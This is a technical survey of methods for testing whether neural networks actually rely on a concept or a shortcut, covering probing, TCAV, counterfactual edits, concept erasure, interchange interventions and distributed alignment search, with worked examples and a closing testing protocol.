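Even a test that played no part in training can mislead about reliance, and researchers disagree about which tests to trust. Those who prefer to fix the training data usually want accuracy on examples where the shortcut fails, while those who study a network's internals want to see its output change when they change its internal representation of the concept. Tests that only observe a network provide the weakest evidence. Changing the representation is more informative, but it can have side effects that make the network seem to rely on the concept when it doesn't, or that hide real reliance.

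### Reading the concept with a probe

The simplest test compares a probe's accuracy on new examples with the accuracy of always guessing the most common label. A useful control, which John Hewitt and Percy Liang introduced in 2019, is to train the same probe on arbitrary labels. If the probe does almost as well on those, its accuracy on the real labels mostly reflects what it can learn by itself.

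High probe accuracy shows that a network encodes a concept, but not that it uses it. In *Amnesic Probing*, linear probes used the activations of the language model BERT to predict whether a word began a phrase. They were right 85.1% of the time, compared with 59.3% for guessing. Erasing this information did not make BERT worse at predicting words (94.0% correct before, 94.2% after). Across six linguistic properties, a small sample, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the damage from erasure was close to zero. Low probe accuracy doesn't establish that a concept is absent either, because a linear probe can miss a concept that the layer encodes nonlinearly.

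### Slopes along a concept vector

Testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), the method of Kim and colleagues, also takes the network's output into account. For a given class and concept,

TCAV score = (examples of the class with ∇h(a) · v > 0) / (all examples of the class).

A score of 0.9 means that a small step along the CAV would raise the class score for 90% of the examples.

Even two random sets of images produce a CAV, so a high score can be meaningless. Kim and colleagues therefore recompute the CAV, typically 500 times, contrasting the concept's images with a different random set each time. They accept the concept only if a t-test shows that the average score differs from 0.5. In one layer of an image classifier, this test removed a misleadingly high score for "dotted" on pictures of zebras.

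The TCAV paper tests its method on four networks trained on captioned pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers. The networks differed in how often the captions they were trained on named the right object. Each network's accuracy was measured on pictures without captions, where it stays high only if the network uses the picture. For cabs, both this accuracy and the TCAV score for the picture were high in every network. For cucumbers, both rose as the captions became less reliable. Saliency maps were far less useful, since fifty people who studied them picked the more important concept 52% of the time, where guessing gives 50%.

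The t-test shows that a score is consistent, not that the effect is large. An average of 0.53 would pass if the scores from 500 runs had a standard deviation of 0.2. Network B's score for shape, which is 100% every time, would also pass.

### Accuracy where the shortcut fails

Accuracy on data where the shortcut fails is better evidence about decisions. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) trained BERT and a similar model, RoBERTa, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. BERT was right on more than 80% of ordinary test pairs but only 52.4% of the pairs in HANS, a test set in which shared words are a misleading cue and guessing gives 50%. RoBERTa scored 74.5% on HANS. When detecting toxic comments, BERT had an average accuracy of 92.6% but only 59.0% in the worst of 16 groups, each defined by a comment's label and the identity it mentioned.

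Low accuracy on such data may mean that the network relies on the shortcut, or that the unusual examples are difficult for other reasons. High accuracy rules out heavy reliance on the shortcut that fails on these data, but the network may still rely on a different one. If every cow in the test photographs wears an ear tag, whether it stands on grass or sand, a network that detects tags will identify every cow correctly.

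### Editing one concept in the input

A more direct test changes one concept in the input and leaves the rest alone. For an input x and its edited version x′, the effect is f(x′) − f(x), where f is the network's output. Suppose a network predicts 2.6 stars for a restaurant review that complains about the service, and 3.9 stars after a person rewrites the complaint as praise. The effect of service on the prediction for that review is 1.3 stars.

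CEBaB, a benchmark that Eldar Abraham and colleagues released in 2022, contains such pairs. People rewrote about 2,300 restaurant reviews to change the description of the food, service, noise or ambiance, and other people rated both versions. Researchers use these pairs to grade explanation methods, such as causal proxy models, by how well they predict an edit's effect on the network's rating. Researchers can also use the human ratings to check whether the network's rating changed as much as it should have.

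Hand-written edits require someone to know which concept to test. UNMASK searches for candidates automatically. It gives a language model training examples without their labels, and the model generates short programs that detect surface patterns, such as whether two sentences share more than two words. For the sentence-pair task, the method began with 625 candidates. Ten remained after it merged duplicates, repaired faulty programs and required each pattern's link with a label to hold in two separate parts of the data.

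GPT-4o then rewrites examples so that a pattern disappears but the correct label stays the same. The program confirms that the pattern is gone, and another language model checks the label. The test computes the average of

p(y | x′) − p(y | x),

where y is the label that the pattern suggests. Ravuru and Srivastava conclude that a network relies on the pattern if this probability falls by more than 3 percentage points and a paired t-test finds the fall significant. The table shows four of the ten patterns. An odds ratio of 10 means that the odds of the label are ten times higher when the pattern is present.

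| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Average shift in BERT | BERT relies on it | RoBERTa relies on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Follows | 3.5 | −15.0 points | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the second sentence | Contradicts | 2.9 | −7.9 points | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "is", "are" or "was" in the first, "no" or "none" in the second | Contradicts | 5.4 | −6.8 points | Yes | No |
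| "Always", "all" or "every" in the first, "never", "none" or "no" in the second | Contradicts | 10.0 | −7.4 points | No | No |

The last pattern has the highest odds ratio, and Ravuru and Srivastava take its failure as evidence that a strong correlation in the data doesn't guarantee reliance. But the test doesn't rule out reliance on this pattern. Its average shift is about as large as those of patterns that passed, and Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test, with only 27 pairs, had about a one-in-three chance of detecting the effect.

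Another concern is that some edits did not preserve the correct label, including six of the 100 audited. Each could lower the probability by up to 100 percentage points, so together they could move the average by as much as 6 points, nearly the size of the smallest effects that passed. Those effects are probably real, though, because the same edits barely changed RoBERTa's output.

Ravuru and Srivastava also tested sentiment classifiers, where words such as "terrible" strongly predicted the label. Removing these words while preserving the sentiment changed BERT's probabilities by less than one point on average, so BERT apparently did not depend on those words.

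An edit changes more than its target. When several patterns occurred in the same example, GPT-4o usually removed them together, so the measured shift in probability for one pattern may include the effects of others. The probability can also shift without changing the decision. Flipping the animal's shape lowers network B's probability of "cow" enough to count as reliance in UNMASK, but B still answers "cow". Testers should therefore report how often the answer changes as well as the shift in probability.

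### Erasing a concept from the activations

Erasure tests remove a property from the network's internal representation instead of rewriting the input. *Amnesic Probing* erases a property from BERT's last layer with INLP, Ravfogel and colleagues' repeated-projection method, then measures how well BERT still predicts words. LEACE could do the erasing in one step. One control deletes the same number of random directions, because any large deletion can do damage. A second control gives the model the labels for the erased property and retrains its final step. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the damage.

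BERT predicted 94% of words correctly before any deletion. The table gives its accuracy afterwards.

| Property | Directions deleted | Random directions | Property erased | Labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 12.3% | 7.1% | 73.8% |
| Part of speech, 45 types | 585 | 56.5% | 12.3% | 92.7% |
| Part of speech, 12 types | 264 | 89.7% | 61.9% | 97.3% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 92.6% | 83.1% | 96.1% |
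| Start of a phrase | 36 | 93.8% | 94.2% | 97.0% |
| End of a phrase | 22 | 93.9% | 94.3% | 96.9% |

The evidence for parts of speech is good. Erasing the 12 types lowered accuracy by 28 points more than deleting the same number of random directions. The evidence for grammatical relations is much weaker than the fall to 7.1% suggests. Erasing them deleted 738 of the layer's 768 dimensions, and deleting 738 random directions did almost as much damage, so only about 5 points of the drop can be due to the choice of directions.

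The results also depend on the task. In this experiment, the input included the word that BERT had to predict. When the researchers hid the word, as in BERT's original training, erasing information about grammatical relations lowered accuracy no more than deleting random directions did. Accuracy fell from 57.7% to 56.2% when they erased information about where phrases end, and to 57.3% when they deleted random directions.

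If deleting the chosen directions harms performance more than deleting random ones does, the chosen directions matter. But they may encode information about more than the named property, as Kumar and colleagues found.

### Scoring activation swaps

Interchange interventions can also test a trained network. The score, interchange intervention accuracy, is the share of swaps after which the network gives the answer that a causal model predicts. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) gives a general theory of when such a model is a faithful simplification of a network, and the theory covers erasure and activation steering as well as swaps.

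For the cow classifier, the causal model has a single variable, shape, and outputs "cow" whenever the shape is a cow's. The table shows four swaps of s, the layer's value for shape.

| Base image | Source image | (s, b) after the swap | Predicted answer | A: 3s | B: s + 2b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Other animal on sand | (−1, 1) | Not a cow | −3, right | 1, wrong |
| Other animal on sand | Cow on grass | (1, −1) | Cow | 3, right | −1, wrong |
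| Cow on grass | Another cow on grass | (1, 1) | Cow | 3, right | 3, right |
| Cow on sand | Other animal on sand | (−1, −1) | Not a cow | −3, right | −3, right |

A scores 100% and B scores 50%, although B never uses shape to decide. B gets credit for the third swap because that swap changes nothing, and for the fourth because B had answered "not a cow" before the swap too. A stricter score uses only the three pairs where the causal model's answer should change, and requires the network's answer to change with it. A then gets three out of three and B gets none.

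### Learning where the concept lies

These swaps assume that one number in the layer represents the shape. Suppose network A's layer instead stores p = (s + b)/√2 and q = (s − b)/√2. If the input shows a cow on grass and the source image shows another animal on grass, swapping only p or only q gives an output of 0. Swapping the combination (p + q)/√2, which equals s, gives −3.

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Atticus Geiger and colleagues introduced in 2023, learns such combinations. It rotates the activations with a matrix, swaps a few of the rotated coordinates between inputs, and rotates the result back. Training changes only the matrix, to make the network's answers after the swap match the causal model's predictions. The score measures how well they match on new pairs of inputs.

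In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) applied DAS to the language model GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete sentences such as "Ann and Bob went out, and Bob gave a book to", where the answer is "Ann". The researchers looked for a direction that represented which of the two names came first. Swapping a single direction in the model's main stream of activations after layer 8 made it choose the wrong name, as intended, in 74.8% of cases. Other experiments on how the model used this direction supported the result.

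### Alignments that are too flexible

A learned alignment can succeed because of the search instead of the network. DAS uses a rotation, which is linear, but the definition of causal abstraction also allows nonlinear alignments. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that, without a limit on the alignment, any algorithm for a task matches any network that solves it. The proof has five assumptions:

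- The possible inputs are countable.
- Different inputs always have different activations, in every layer.
- Every layer can produce every possible answer, given suitable activations.
- The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

If each input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can recover the input from its activation and compute whatever variable the algorithm needs. After a swap, it can output an activation that leads to the required answer, so the map is in effect carrying out the algorithm itself.

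Sutter and colleagues showed that training can find such maps. On the two-names task, nonlinear alignments reached 100% interchange accuracy on held-out sentences for Pythia language models with random weights. They could also align the algorithm with trained models too small to learn the task. The largest model they tested began to learn it after about 3,000 training steps, but the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect at every step. Linear alignments came close to perfect only for the fully trained model.

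One argument for linear alignments is that, according to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025), nobody has yet found a causal variable that a pretrained large language model represents nonlinearly. But small recurrent networks do have such representations, so a linear search may miss some concepts. A linear search can also produce false successes. In tests on the CausalGym benchmark, DAS produced effects even in a newly initialised model. Testers should therefore run the same search on an untrained copy of the network, and trust a high score only if the copy scores much lower.

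### Dormant pathways

Makelov and colleagues describe another false success in a small network whose three hidden units hold (x, 0, x) for input x. Its output is 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first unit never affects the output, and the second could but is always zero. Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. Swapping along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the hidden units from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), so the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. This matches the output for the source input, but the third unit, which normally determines the output, still holds 1.

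They found a similar effect inside GPT-2's layer 8, in a block that earlier research had found to contribute little to the two-names task. Swapping the whole block slightly strengthened the model's preference for the right name. Swapping one learned direction within the block removed 46.7% of that preference. When Makelov and colleagues left out the part of the direction that cannot affect the block's output, the figure fell to 13.5%. The same check barely affected the direction in the main stream, where the figure went from 140.7% to 127.5%. (Above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name on average.)

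In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) respond that this is a fact about distributed representations, not an illusion. They apply the check to the third unit of the small network, which everyone agrees carries the answer. Removing the part of the unit's direction that can't affect the output leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2). A swap along this remaining part gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the check seems to reject the correct direction.

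This result holds only if the shortened direction keeps its reduced length. A swap along a direction normally uses a vector of length one, and rescaling the direction to that length makes the output 5 again. But the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 then passes the check too, because only one direction in this network can affect the output. We can't tell from this small network whether the check works. Makelov and colleagues note that rotating its hidden layer would exchange the roles of the two directions.

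Wu and colleagues also argue that the GPT-2 result was too weak to count as a finding. The direction in the block changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases, whereas their own work with the language model Alpaca reached about 85%. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this objection, noting that several parts of a model can contribute to one decision, so a part can matter without changing the answer on its own. Even so, a tester who required both a high score and an effect from swapping the whole block would have rejected this direction.

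### When a part does more than the whole

*Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) turns that comparison into a general check. The paper proves that, for small changes, the effects of swapping perpendicular parts of an activation add up to the effect of swapping all of it. One part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if swapping the rest changes the output in the opposite direction.

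Suppose the output equals the first of two activations, and the source's activations differ from the base's by (3, 4). Replacing both base activations with the source's raises the output by 3. Replacing only the component along (2, 1)/√5 raises it by 4, and replacing only the perpendicular component lowers it by 1. A search that rewards larger effects will prefer the direction with an effect of 4, even though the network's outputs on the two inputs differ by only 3.

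This happens often in trained models. In one test, researchers gave a film review to a 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen model and measured each effect as a percentage of the change from replacing the whole input. At one word in layer 10, swapping the whole activation produced 10% of that change, while swapping only the part along a direction learned by DAS produced 86%. Just before the output, DAS produced nearly three times the full change. Training DAS to match a target effect, rather than maximize it, removed most of the excess. Even the direction that Makelov and colleagues regard as faithful had a larger effect (140.7%) than the whole stream (123.6%).

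Tanyel and Ayvaz recommend measuring the effect of swapping the whole activation at the same place, alone or together with another region, and reporting the effect of the learned swap as a multiple of it. They advise against concluding that the network uses that place if only the learned swap has an effect. This check measures the size of an effect but does not identify which concept caused it. A whole swap changes every concept that differs between the two inputs, so the inputs should differ only in the concept under test.

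### Backup routes and unrealistic activations

Deleting part of a network can also hide its reliance on a concept. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by Thomas McGrath and colleagues (2023) that later parts of a language model can compensate when researchers disable an earlier one. Suppose network B stores a second copy of b, which a later unit uses only when the first copy is zero. Deleting the first copy leaves every answer unchanged, so an erasure test misses the network's reliance on the background. Replacing the first copy with the value for sand changes the output for a cow on grass from 3 to −1, because the replacement value isn't zero and the backup stays off. Other backup routes might respond to swaps too, whereas editing the photograph changes both copies of b.

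Grant and colleagues showed that swaps can also create activations that no real input produces. Checking that the change is small does not rule this out. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that a swap along one direction never moves an activation further than the full difference between two real inputs, but it can still activate a normally inactive route. A better check compares the swapped activation with real activations that have the same combination of concepts.

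### A practical protocol

Editing an input may change something besides the intended concept, and swapping activations may create an effect that the network never produces by itself. Because the two tests fail for different reasons, evidence from both is much stronger than a high score on one.

A test can also become much less informative once training has used it, as the experiments with penalties and probes showed. Evidence for a network trained on swaps should therefore come from edited inputs, while a network trained on edited inputs should be tested with other kinds of edit or with swaps. Using a test's results to choose training settings has the same effect.

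These findings suggest the following procedure:

1. **Reserve a test.** Before training, state which decisions should change with the concept and by how much, and set aside examples that will influence neither training nor the choice of settings.
2. **Refit the probes.** Train new probes on the finished network, using examples in which the intended and unwanted concepts vary separately. Use them to choose where to intervene.
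3. **Break the correlation.** Measure accuracy separately for each combination of label and unwanted concept. If the true accuracy in a group is 80%, the margin of error is about 8 points with 100 examples and 16 points with 25.
4. **Edit the inputs.** Change the intended concept in some examples and the unwanted one in others. Include edits of similar size that should not matter, have people check a sample, and record how often the answer changes.
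5. **Swap the activations.** Fit a linear alignment on one set of pairs and score it on another. Compare the result with random directions, an untrained copy of the network and a swap of the whole activation.
6. **Compare the results example by example.** Use the same examples for edits and swaps, and change the concept to the same value in both.

If the edits and swaps disagree, the pattern of disagreement suggests what to investigate next.

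| Edit changes the answer | Swap changes the answer | Likely explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The network relies on the concept, and the swapped part carries it |
| Yes | No | The concept takes another route, or the edit changed something else |
| No | Yes | The swap opened a dormant pathway, or the edit did not really change the concept |
| No | No | The network does not rely on the concept for this example, or both changes missed it |

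Comparing only the totals can be misleading. Suppose edits change the answer on 60 of 100 images, and swaps also change it on 60. If the two effects were independent, both methods would change the answer on about 36 of the same images. An overlap of 55 would suggest that both methods are changing the same thing, while an overlap of 38 would be close to chance.
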